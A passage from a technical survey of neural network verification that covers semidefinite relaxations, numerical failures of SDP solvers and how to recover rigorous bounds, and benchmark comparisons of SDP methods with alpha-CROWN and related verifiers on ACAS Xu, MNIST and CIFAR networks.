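| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
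| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The benefit of the partial method depends heavily on the network. It settled 99 more queries than ordinary Marabou, but 65 of these came from the network with eight layers of 100 neurons. It settled only three more on each of the networks with five and fourteen layers, and no more on the one with sign and max functions.

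The overall ranking does not hold for the network with bilinear functions, which multiply neurons together, and softmax functions, which turn scores into probabilities. On this network, the exhaustive version's tighter bounds let it settle all 36 queries, while the partial method settled 29. The exhaustive version took an average of 6,485 seconds per settled query, compared with 54 for the partial method. On the other networks, it often used the whole time limit on constraints and had no time left for the search.

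Computing joint constraints made easy queries slower. On every network except the one with sigmoids, Shmuel and Katz found dozens of queries that both ordinary Marabou and the partial method settled quickly, so the joint constraints weren't needed there. The average time per settled query still fell from 751 to 619 seconds, but the two averages cover different sets of queries. A simple remedy would be to run DeepPoly and a short search first, then compute joint constraints only for the queries that remain, much as PRIMA does.

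Shmuel and Katz also tested which parts of the method matter. When they chose neurons at random instead of by branching score, the method settled 273 queries instead of 301. The whole difference came from two networks, one with sign and max functions (9 instead of 18) and one with bilinear and softmax functions (10 instead of 29). On the four leaky-ReLU networks, the branching score did no better than random choice, even on the eight-layer network where joint constraints helped most. Stopping after one round instead of ten settled 298 queries and cut the average time to 451 seconds, so most users could skip the later rounds. Forward and backward LPs without any joint constraints settled only 194 queries, which suggests that these constraints account for most of the gain. The comparison may not fully isolate their effect, because the partial method also tunes the slopes of the separate relaxations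 before its final LPs.

Shmuel and Katz built the exhaustive version themselves from the same components as the partial method, and they did not test PRIMA or k-ReLU. The exhaustive version settled 94 queries, which shows that this way of making joint constraints is too slow to apply everywhere on a dual-core machine, but PRIMA's faster approximations might do better. The networks are also small, and the implementation does not use a GPU.

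A verifier could also choose polytope facets this way, by treating only a few neurons jointly. A branching score could pick ten neurons in a layer of 50, which would reduce the pair facets from 4,900 to 180. Neither Khalife and colleagues nor Shmuel and Katz tried this. The results with random neurons are a reason to compare any such score with a random choice.

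## Numerical failures and how to check the bounds

The propagated polytopes are only as reliable as the SDP solutions behind them. In a deep network, the solver may stop before reaching a good solution, and even a solution it reports as optimal usually violates the matrix inequality slightly. If an offset is too small, the verifier may remove a neuron that is sometimes active, and every later bound could then be wrong.

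### Strict feasibility

Each SDP has a primal problem, which optimizes over matrices P of pairwise products, and a dual problem, which optimizes over multipliers. No primal value can exceed a dual value, so when the gap between them is close to zero, both solutions are close to optimal.

Interior-point solvers, the usual choice for SDPs, approach the optimum from inside the feasible set. They add a penalty that grows without limit as any eigenvalue of P approaches zero, and reduce its weight step by step. This requires a strictly feasible P, meaning a feasible P whose eigenvalues are all positive. The matrix ξξᵀ from one run of the network has only one positive eigenvalue, but an average of these matrices over many runs is also feasible and can have more.

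Strict feasibility matters because of a theorem stated in the *VSDP 2020 manual* (Jansson, 2022). If the primal is strictly feasible and its optimal value is finite, the primal and dual optimal values are equal and some set of multipliers attains the dual optimum. The same holds with the primal and dual exchanged. In network verification the two values should always agree, because Ueda and colleagues prove that the feasible matrices P form a bounded set, which makes the dual strictly feasible. But if no P is strictly feasible, there may be no optimal multipliers, only ever larger ones that approach the optimal value.

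For example, suppose that both bounds on a neuron's post-activation a are 0, so the range constraint becomes −a² ≥ 0. With multiplier λ, the S-procedure proves a ≤ d only if −λa² + a − d ≤ 0 for every real number a, which requires d ≥ 1/(4λ). No finite λ is enough to prove a ≤ 0, and proving a ≤ 10⁻⁶ requires λ to be at least 250,000. A solver minimizing d therefore keeps increasing λ until rounding errors dominate.

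### Failures in deeper networks

Ueda and colleagues found that the feasible set has almost no interior for deep networks, a problem they named interior-point vanishing. They measured the interior by solving another SDP to maximize the smallest eigenvalue of P. For MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, the average maximum fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, the solver finished only 18% of the problems, even with 512-bit arithmetic. The average was then slightly negative, which is impossible in exact arithmetic and so must come from numerical error.

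They then tested how often ordinary solvers succeed on full-size MNIST images. The test used 35 ReLU networks with 2 to 16 layers of 20 neurons, with five networks and ten images at each depth. The SDPs used hidden-layer bounds from alpha-CROWN. A run counted as a success if the primal-dual gap fell below 10⁻⁶. The table shows the success rates for two existing formulations and two modified ones. LayerSDP is a later version of the SDP by Raghunathan and colleagues that uses the layer structure and adds triangle constraints.

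| Layers | Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP | LayerSDP | ReLU equation loosened by 0.01 | Hidden-layer bound constraints removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

A solver that failed in this table may still have produced a usable bound, since suboptimal multipliers can prove one. Ueda and colleagues avoided first-order methods, which use only gradients, because these cannot show whether a solution is optimal, and they expect the missing interior to affect such methods even more. But verification needs only a valid bound. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) applies a first-order method to the dual, using only forward and backward passes through the network. On two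 networks not trained for verification, this method raised the share of images verified from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

The evidence that vanishing affects standard benchmark networks is weaker. Ueda and colleagues tested one query on each of four networks with 100 neurons per layer, this time in ordinary double precision. Two of the two-layer networks had smallest eigenvalues of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is more room than the average two-layer network had in their main experiment. The other two values were negative, and the one further from zero was −1.8 × 10⁻⁴, for a nine-layer network. The negative values show that the solver was inaccurate, but they don't measure how much room there was.

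### Inactive neurons and small weights

Ueda and colleagues prove that two kinds of neuron can remove the interior or make it very small. The first is an inactive neuron whose upper bound is 0. The range constraint forces its diagonal entry in P to be 0, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have only positive eigenvalues. A single such neuron anywhere in the network is therefore enough to remove the interior.

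Deleting the neurons already proved inactive may not be enough, because fast bounding methods miss some inactive neurons. Ueda and colleagues argue that the ones left over cause the failures. The proof does not quite establish this, because an undetected inactive neuron still has a positive upper bound u′ in the SDP. Its range constraint gives P_aa ≤ u′a, where P_aa is the neuron's diagonal entry. Since a² ≤ P_aa, the entry has a maximum of u′². The interior therefore need not disappear, but a neuron with u′ = 0.001 limits the smallest eigenvalue to 10⁻⁶.

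The second kind of neuron has very small incoming weights and a very small bias. In the geometric picture of the SDP, a post-activation's vector can't be longer than its pre-activation's vector. The pre-activation's vector is a weighted sum of the previous layer's vectors and the unit vector for the constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

P_aa ≤ (b² + ‖w‖²)(1 + t),

where w and b are the neuron's weights and bias, and t is a bound on the sum of the previous layer's squared vector lengths. If b and w are tiny, so is the smallest eigenvalue of P.

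Small weights are probably not the main cause, though. Ueda and colleagues rescaled each layer, without changing the network's output, so that no neuron had a very small weight vector. This solved only 8% of the ten-layer problems and none of the twelve-layer ones. A general-purpose rescaling of P did no better.

### Whether hidden-layer bounds help or harm the SDP

The last column of the table shows the most surprising result, given how much effort the method spends on hidden-layer bounds. Deleting the constraints that contain these bounds, while keeping the input constraints, raised the success rate from 0% to 100% at 12 layers and to 66% at 16. The resulting bounds were almost as tight as LayerSDP's, and they are still sound because deleting a constraint only sets its multiplier to zero. Ueda and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had no good reason to carry these constraints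 over from linear relaxations, which do need them.

However, the tightness comparison includes only problems that every method solved. LayerSDP solved 2% of the ten-layer problems and none of the deeper ones, so almost all of the comparison comes from networks with eight layers or fewer. It therefore can't establish how much the constraints would improve tightness at the depths where removing them matters most.

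Removing the constraints does not fully restore the interior. In the experiment with small images, the smallest eigenvalue at eight layers rose from about 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but at twelve layers it was again indistinguishable from zero. Since the solver succeeded on every twelve-layer problem in the main test, the eigenvalue alone does not explain the failures. Fewer constraints may help in other ways.

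Adding or tightening bounds did help in other studies. Raghunathan and colleagues could certify few test images without the bound constraints. On six-layer ACAS Xu networks, Khalife and colleagues made the output intervals 27% to 30% narrower by replacing IBP bounds with propagated ones.

Depth explains part of the disagreement with Khalife and colleagues. At six layers, both existing formulations solved every problem in the table, so the removal had no numerical failures to fix. The ACAS Xu networks are wider, but their depth is outside the range where Ueda and colleagues saw success rates collapse.

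The two experiments also differ because Khalife and colleagues replace loose bounds with tight ones, while Ueda and colleagues remove alpha-CROWN bounds altogether. A constraint has no effect if the rest of the SDP already implies a stronger one. This happens in the first layer of the two-neuron example, where the optimal multipliers of the hidden-layer bounds are all zero and removing these constraints leaves the offset at 1 + √2. Tighter bounds might still exclude solutions that looser ones allow. Neither paper compares using propagated bounds with using no bound constraints, which would settle the question for polytope propagation.

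Bounds also help identify which neurons to remove before the SDP starts. Ueda and colleagues use bounds this way in every experiment, though only to remove inactive neurons. In the example, suppose that the verifier leaves the third neuron in the SDP for the output 0.4 − a₃. Without hidden-layer bound constraints, the relaxation allows a₃ to reach (3 + 2√2)/10, or about 0.58. With the IBP bounds as constraints, it still allows more than 0.5. The lower bound on the output is negative either way, so the answer is "unknown". The propagated bound allows the verifier to remove the neuron first, which settles the query.

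Finally, the formulations and the measures of success differ. Ueda and colleagues solve one SDP over the whole network and require a tiny gap. Khalife and colleagues solve a sequence of SDPs that starts with one layer, search directly for multipliers, and report interval widths and running times. Large gaps could have gone unnoticed in their results, but would not have made the bounds unsound.

A verifier should therefore always compute the bounds and use them to remove stable neurons. For networks of up to about six layers, it can also keep the bounds as constraints. For deeper networks, it makes sense to solve the SDP both with and without these constraints, correct both offsets as described below, and keep the smaller offset. One could also drop only the constraints for neurons with very small upper bounds, since those constraints restrict P the most, but Ueda and colleagues did not try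 this.

They also considered facial reduction, a standard technique that rewrites an SDP in fewer dimensions so that an interior exists again. They did not test it because it requires solving more SDPs, which can have numerical problems too.

### Why a reported optimum is not a proof

An SDP solver works in floating-point arithmetic and stops when the constraints hold approximately. Ueda and colleagues found a case where the commercial solver MOSEK returned a solution that violated the equality constraints by about 10⁻⁶. MOSEK also has a setting that tolerates slightly negative eigenvalues in a matrix that should have none. Such errors are harmless in many engineering problems, but the S-procedure requires the matrix inequality to hold exactly.

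The error can make a bound false. In a small example from the manual for VSDP, a package that computes rigorous bounds for SDPs, the true minimum is −0.5. The solver SeDuMi terminates normally and returns a dual value of about −0.499997, which should be a lower bound but lies above the minimum. SeDuMi's primal value is also lower than its dual value, which cannot happen with exact solutions. VSDP corrects the lower bound to about −0.500004.

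Such errors are more likely and harder to notice when the feasible set has no interior. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (Jansson, 2007) explains that for some SDPs, a tiny change in the data can change the optimal value enormously while the solver's stopping conditions still appear to hold. *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming* (Jansson, Chaykin and Keil) reports a test of the solver SDPT3 on 85 benchmark problems, 32 of which were ill-posed in this sense. The solver gave no warning on 27 of those 32. In another test, SDPT3 reported normal termination on a problem with no feasible primal solution and returned 28 and 143 as its two optimal values.

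### Recovering a rigorous bound

A verifier can turn the solver's approximate multipliers into a proof without solving the SDP again. It first sets any negative multiplier of an inequality to zero. Next it computes the residual matrix

S = λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + … + T(d),

which should have no positive eigenvalue. Let η ≥ 0 be a proven upper bound on its largest eigenvalue. For every run of the network, ξᵀSξ ≤ η‖ξ‖². The multiplier terms are still nonnegative, so

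cᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ d + ηR,

where R is any upper bound on ‖ξ‖². The verifier therefore only has to increase the offset by ηR, which changes the corner entry of T(d) from −d to −(d + ηR).

The verifier computes R from the hidden-layer bounds by adding up the largest possible square of each entry of ξ, so the bounds are useful here even if the SDP doesn't contain them.

For the two-neuron example, suppose that a solver returns multipliers rounded to two decimals: 0.71 for each a(z − a), 0.85 for 1 − x₁² and 0.35 for 1 − x₂². It reports the offset d = 2.41. This can't be a valid solution, because the smallest offset the SDP can prove is about 2.414. The largest eigenvalue of S is about 0.0033, so we can take η = 0.0034. Each input has a square of at most 1 and each post-activation a square of at most 4, which gives R = 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 11. The corrected bound is

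a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.41 + 0.0034 × 11 ≈ 2.447.

This is still below 2.5, so the third neuron is inactive despite the crude rounding.

Jansson and colleagues prove a more general version that covers every feasible matrix P. Their correction multiplies by the dimension of the matrix, which is unnecessary here because the bound only has to hold for actual runs of the network. In their benchmarks, the median time to compute the rigorous bound from the dual solution was 4.5% of the solver's time. They use interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, because the eigenvalue bound and the entries of S must both account for rounding.

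The correction can be too large to be useful. With 300 neurons whose post-activations can each reach 100, R is about 3 million, and an eigenvalue error of 10⁻⁶ raises the offset by 3. Halving all the bounds would cut this increase to about a quarter. Another remedy is to solve the SDP again with a small safety margin, as Jansson and colleagues do when they have no bound on P. For the facet SDP, this means requiring every eigenvalue of S to be at most −ε instead of 0. If the solver's error is smaller than ε, the new solution satisfies the original inequality and needs no correction.

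The LPs that bound the next layer need a similar repair. Suppose that an LP solver returns nonnegative weights yⱼ for the facets cⱼᵀa ≤ dⱼ, and that the verifier wants an upper bound on wᵀa. The weighted sum of the facet directions should equal w, but rounding leaves a residual r = w − Σyⱼcⱼ. Since each aᵢ lies between 0 and u′ᵢ,

wᵀa ≤ Σyⱼdⱼ + Σmax(rᵢ, 0)u′ᵢ.

The verifier should make these corrections before it uses a bound to remove a neuron or tighten a constraint. Otherwise the error carries over into the next layer's SDPs, where the bound is assumed to be correct.

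Even a rigorous bound applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that in double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0 from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 evaluates to 1. Hardware that changes the order of additions can therefore change a neuron's value. A proof for the deployed network would have to cover every order and precision that the hardware may use. Khalife and colleagues leave floating-point errors to future work.

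### Checks, from the quickest to the slowest

The verifier should first check the solver's status and the primal-dual gap. A large positive gap suggests the bound is loose, while a clearly negative gap means at least one of the two solutions violates its constraints. Very large multipliers are another warning sign, as the single-neuron example showed. If the solver fails, the verifier can still try to correct the multipliers the solver returned. If the resulting bound is too loose, the previous bound remains valid.

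The next check is to compare each new interval with the one from IBP. If the SDP contains the IBP bounds as constraints, a looser result means the solver stopped early or lost accuracy. Without these constraints, a looser result can be correct. If the two intervals do not overlap, at least one is wrong, and the verifier should stop instead of intersecting them.

The third check is to run the network on sampled inputs and test whether the post-activations of every layer lie inside that layer's polytope. A violation larger than rounding error proves that a facet is wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove that the facets are correct, because random samples can easily miss an error. In the two-neuron example, only about 1.3% of random inputs would violate a false facet a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.95, although the corner (1, 1) would. The samples should therefore include corners of the input box and inputs found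 by gradient ascent on each facet's left-hand side.

The last and slowest check is to give the bounds to an independent verifier. Khalife and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to check the output bounds of an aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. To check a hidden-layer bound, the user can cut the network off at that layer and verify the facet as a property. If there are too many facets to check, the user can start with those that prove a neuron stable by a small margin, because a small error there would change which neurons the verifier removes. The second verifier should load the original network file, because a mistake in converting the weights would otherwise affect both results.

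## Measured gains and running times of semidefinite methods

Most of the evidence on polytope propagation comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The verification benchmark has 45 ReLU networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five instructions. The aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score.

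### Output bounds on ACAS Xu

Khalife and colleagues bounded the outputs over the input region of property 1, which describes a distant and much slower aircraft and requires the first output to stay at or below 1,500. They compared three versions of their SDP with alpha-CROWN and with NNV and CORA, two tools that propagate geometric sets through a network. The table gives averages over the networks, and the SDP times include only the time spent in the solver.

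| Method | Width of the first output's interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| alpha-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| SDP with separate ReLU constraints and IBP bounds | 182.2 | 8.3 s per output bound |
| The same SDP with block constraints | 128.2 | 239 s per output bound |
| The same SDP with block constraints and propagated polytopes | 93.1 | 258 s per output bound, plus the propagation |

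With all components enabled, the interval is a quarter as wide as alpha-CROWN's, and the ratio is almost the same for the other four outputs. More than half of this reduction comes from the simplest SDP, which takes only 8.3 seconds per bound. Block constraints narrow the interval by another 30% but take 29 times as long. Khalife and colleagues did not test propagated polytopes without block constraints, so it is unclear whether a user could skip the blocks and still get most of the benefit.

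The propagated bounds can only increase the number of stable neurons, which should make the final SDP smaller. But the average solver time rose from 239 to 258 seconds, so on these networks the propagation saved no solver time on average to offset the time it took.

Interval widths also don't directly measure how many queries a method settles. Khalife and colleagues proved properties 1, 3 and 4 for every network to which they apply, splitting the input region wherever a single SDP was inconclusive, but they do not report how many splits this took. Properties 3 and 4 require that the first output is not the lowest of the five, so at least one of the differences y₂ − y₁, …, y₅ − y₁ must be at most zero. One SDP can check all four differences together by looking for nonnegative weights, not all zero, that make their weighted sum at most zero for every input. If such weights exist, at least one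 difference is at most zero at each input, though not necessarily the same one.

### Gains in the hidden layers

Polytopes built from coordinate facets and 25 singular vectors gave hidden intervals that were narrower than IBP's by an average of 39.3% in the fifth layer and 61.9% in the sixth. When Khalife and colleagues added facets for pairs of neurons, the reduction in the deepest layer rose to between 96% and 98%.

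IBP is easy to improve on at this depth. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues on MNIST networks, alpha-CROWN's hidden intervals were 97% narrower than IBP's and took about five seconds to compute. The networks are different, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that alpha-CROWN's hidden-layer bounds on ACAS Xu could be at least as good as those from the smaller set of facets.

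The polytopes still contain information that alpha-CROWN does not capture, since its output intervals became about 33% narrower when Khalife and colleagues gave it the propagated bounds. A reduction of this size would bring the width of the first output from 373.3 to about 250, which is still wider than the 182.2 from the simplest SDP, which used only IBP bounds. On these networks, the SDP's advantage over alpha-CROWN therefore seems to come more from how it relaxes the final query than from the bounds on the hidden neurons.

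Khalife and colleagues did not try starting the propagation from alpha-CROWN's intervals instead of IBP's. This would be a natural next step and would add only a few seconds.

### A time budget for the polytopes

The average solver time for one facet direction rose from 0.03 seconds at the first layer to 14.2 seconds at the sixth. If no neurons are stable, the SDP matrix grows from 56 rows to 306 over the same layers. In that case, solver time would grow with roughly the 3.6th power of the matrix size.

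A rough estimate of the total from these figures is probably too high, because it assumes that the verifier computes every facet, including those for neurons it could have removed as stable.

| Work for one network | SDPs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, coordinate facets and 25 singular vectors | 125 | 30 minutes |
| Layer 6, all pairwise facets | 4,900 | 19 hours |
| Lower and upper bounds on the five outputs | 10 | 43 minutes |

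The first row counts each singular vector once, and using both signs would raise the time to 36 minutes. If the time per direction grows by the same factor from each layer to the next, the first five layers add about 40% to the time for the sixth. Propagation with the smaller set of facets then takes about 42 minutes, about as long as the final output bounds take. Running the SDPs in each layer in parallel shortens the elapsed time.

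Together, the propagation and the output bounds take about 85 minutes of solver time, about 1,600 times as long as alpha-CROWN. Khalife and colleagues compare one pass of each method despite this difference. They acknowledge that a complete verifier can use branch and bound to reach tighter or even exact output ranges, but they do not run one for the same amount of time.

ACAS Xu is a favourable case for branch and bound because the networks have only five inputs. Cutting each input range into four pieces gives 1,024 boxes, which alpha-CROWN could bound in sequence in about 53 minutes. A GPU could process many at once. Because each box is much smaller than the original region, its bounds are tighter and more of its neurons are stable. I would not expect the SDP to keep its fourfold advantage in such a test, though nobody has run it. With hundreds of inputs, dividing every range is impossible,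 and the verifier has to choose its splits much more carefully.

### How width and depth change the result

Khalife and colleagues also ran a benchmark that separates the effects of width and depth in networks with tanh neurons. They tested all 27 combinations of 10, 20 or 40 inputs, 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer, averaging over 100 networks with random weights for each combination. The SDP used the nine quadratic inequalities that their fitting procedure produced for tanh. In the table, a positive percentage means that alpha-CROWN's output intervals were wider than the SDP's.

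| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | alpha-CROWN's width relative to the SDP's | SDP time (s) | alpha-CROWN time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | −1.5% | 0.59 | 3.35 |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | −24.5% | 3.66 | 23.16 |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | +2.0% | 10.82 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +10.1% | 300.8 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +2.6% | 1.65 | 3.80 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | −13.8% | 6.29 | 22.44 |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | +18.7% | 17.67 | 3.29 |
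| 40 | 6 | 64 | +24.8% | 378.0 | 21.7 |

The SDP does best on wide networks with many inputs. With 64 neurons per layer, alpha-CROWN's intervals were wider than the SDP's at every depth and input size, by up to 26.6%. With 16 neurons per layer, alpha-CROWN's intervals were 7.9% narrower on average. Extra depth helped the SDP in wide networks but hurt it in narrow ones.

One possible reason for the poor results on narrow, deep networks is that the SDP uses the same nine inequalities for every neuron. They hold for all pre-activations between −20 and 20, whereas alpha-CROWN fits its lines to each neuron's own range. The SDP can exploit more dependence between neurons in wide layers, which may outweigh this disadvantage.

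The running times follow a different pattern. Alpha-CROWN's time depends mostly on depth, while the SDP's depends on the total number of neurons. With 10 inputs and 64 neurons per layer, going from two layers to six triples the number of neurons and multiplies the SDP's time by 28, close to the cube of three. The SDP was therefore faster on the narrow networks, where its bounds were often looser, and much slower on the wide ones, where they were tighter. (The SDPs ran on a desktop computer and alpha-CROWN on a cloud GPU, so only large differences in time mean much.)

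The choice of quadratic constraints mattered more than the choice between an SDP and linear bounds. When the SDP used only the two generic inequalities for tanh instead of all nine, its intervals were 39% to 95% wider and it took 40% to 95% less time. Those wider intervals were also wider than alpha-CROWN's in every row of the table.

The gain was also much smaller on a trained network. For the aircraft controller with tanh neurons, the SDP bounds were on average 1.2% tighter than alpha-CROWN's. Computing them in 360 directions took 28.5 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for alpha-CROWN.

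### SDP-CROWN and Euclidean balls

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu and colleagues avoid large matrices by adding an SDP-derived formula to linear bound propagation. They designed it for Euclidean balls, which limit the sum of the squared changes to the input coordinates. Unlike a box, a ball does not let every coordinate reach its extreme at the same time.

The simplest case is a layer of n ReLUs whose pre-activations z lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero. Linear bound propagation needs a lower bound on cᵀReLU(z) of the form gᵀz + h. For a fixed slope vector g, the best offset h is the minimum of cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz. Neuron i contributes (cᵢ − gᵢ)|zᵢ| to this difference if zᵢ is positive and gᵢ|zᵢ| if it is negative. Its contribution is therefore at least mᵢ|zᵢ|, where

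mᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0).

If each zᵢ can independently range over [−ρ, ρ], the minimum is −ρ(|m₁| + … + |mₙ|). If z is instead restricted to the ball of radius ρ, the minimum is −ρ√(m₁² + … + mₙ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second minimum is smaller in absolute value by a factor of at most √n, which is reached when all the mᵢ are equal. The two minima are the same when only one mᵢ is nonzero.

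For a ball around another centre ẑ, Chiu and colleagues use the dual of an SDP to derive the offset

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ], with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

This offset is valid for every λ > 0, so the method can tune λ by gradient steps along with alpha-CROWN's slopes. The √n result covers only a single layer with a ball centred at zero. For deeper networks and other centres, the evidence is experimental.

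The two-neuron example shows the full gain for n = 2. A disc of radius √2 contains the input box, and the first layer's weights stretch every vector by √2, so the pre-activations lie in a disc of radius 2. To bound a₁ + a₂ from above, set both entries of c to −1 and both entries of g to −½, the slope of the triangles' upper sides. Then m₁ = m₂ = −½ and the offset is −√2, which gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + √2 = x₁ + √2.

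The triangles gave x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1 in the box, the new bound is about 2.41, the same as the basic SDP's, and it proves the third neuron inactive without a solver. If the input region is the whole disc, the bound is 2√2, or about 2.83. This bound is exact because the input (√2, 0) attains it.

Enclosing the input box in a ball works less well when there are many inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, the ball's radius is 28 times the box's half-width, so the enclosure can loosen the bounds as much as the formula tightens them.

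### Verified accuracy on larger networks

SDP-CROWN also needs a ball for each later layer. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the input radius by the largest singular value of each weight matrix in turn. The product of these values is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the product is large, the balls become too large to be useful.

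Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all their test networks to keep the product close to 1. They measured verified accuracy, the share of 200 test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The table compares SDP-CROWN with alpha-CROWN, with beta-CROWN (its branch-and-bound extension, limited here to 300 seconds) and with a proof that uses only the product of singular values. The last column gives an upper limit on verified accuracy from a gradient-based attack.

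| Network | Neurons | alpha-CROWN | beta-CROWN | Product only | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% (0.02 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% (1 s) | 79.5% (88 s) | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

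On the large networks, SDP-CROWN verifies far more images than either linear method. Much of this success is due to the training, because on the large MNIST network the product of singular values alone comes within 2.5 percentage points of SDP-CROWN's result in about a second. On the smallest network, a full SDP verified 53% of the images, close to the upper limit and well above SDP-CROWN. It took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other networks.

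The retraining also makes the networks less accurate. The later paper on affine images includes two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one retrained in this way and one trained normally. The retrained network classifies 87.5% of images correctly and the normal one 98.5%. The product of singular values is 1.14 for the retrained network and 1,132 for the normal one.

In that paper, Chiu and colleagues adapt the method to networks without this kind of training. They keep each layer's tilted ellipsoid and optimize the slopes freely instead of taking them from alpha-CROWN. Using the tilted ellipsoid exactly would require a large matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. They instead require each diagonal entry to be at least as large as a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which is a stricter condition but quick to check. In convolutional layers most of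 those entries are zero, so a GPU can compute the sums without storing the full matrix.

The next table gives verified accuracy and average time per image on five networks without the special training. Branch and bound had a limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | beta-CROWN | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Affine-image version with branch and bound | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
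| MNIST, normal training | 29.5% (109 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 24% (105 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (CNN-A-Adv) | 12.5% (122 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (CNN-A-Adv4) | 12.5% (118 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

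This is stronger evidence than the ACAS Xu comparison because it includes a branch-and-bound verifier with a generous time limit. Even without branching, the affine-image version verified more images than beta-CROWN on every network and took at most a fifth of the time. But all the inputs were Euclidean balls. Chiu and colleagues derive a version for boxes but do not test it, so the results don't show that it would beat alpha-CROWN on the box queries that most verification benchmarks use.

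### Smaller and faster SDPs

A classifier with 100 classes normally needs 99 SDPs per image, one for each wrong class. To speed up the SDP itself, *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one by adding a variable for each wrong class that indicates whether that class is the strongest rival. It also replaces the single large matrix with smaller ones that each cover two consecutive layers, and removes stable neurons using bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN.

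Removing a stable active neuron is more complicated here than in the single-matrix SDP. Substituting its linear formula can create products of neurons in non-consecutive layers, and none of the small matrices contains these products. Boyer and colleagues replace the products with linear bounds, which saves time but loosens the relaxation. On the 9x100 network, removing these neurons cut the running time of the combined SDP by more than 60% when there were over 1.5 times as many stable active neurons as unstable ones.

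The table compares the combined SDP with an earlier method that also uses small matrices but solves a separate SDP for each class. It shows how many correctly classified images each method certified and the average time per image.

| Network | Combined SDP | One SDP per class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9x100 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) |
| MNIST, 9x200 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) |
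| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | 72,136 s for a single image |

With 100 classes, combining them reduces the time from 20 hours to 35 minutes. With ten classes, the combined SDP is slower, and on 9x100 it also certifies fewer images. The CIFAR-100 network labelled only 139 of 1,000 images correctly. Even the shortest of these times is more than nine minutes per image on a 64-core machine.

In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) start from a tighter SDP, which requires the product of every pair of nonnegative neuron values in the network to be nonnegative, instead of only pairs within blocks. To solve it faster, they write the matrix P as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, which replaces about n² unknowns with 2n. On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the result matched the exact answer in 95% of queries. In a separate timing test, the two-column version's running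 time grew much more slowly than that of an interior-point solver, which ran out of memory on a network with 11 layers of 11 neurons.

The two-column problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal and whose value may not be a valid bound. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues check each solution by searching for multipliers that prove it optimal. This search is currently an SDP of the same size as the original, so a user who needs a proof does not yet save time. They point out that any suitable multipliers would do, not only the best ones, and leave a faster search to future work.

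## Why tighter hidden-layer bounds bring diminishing returns

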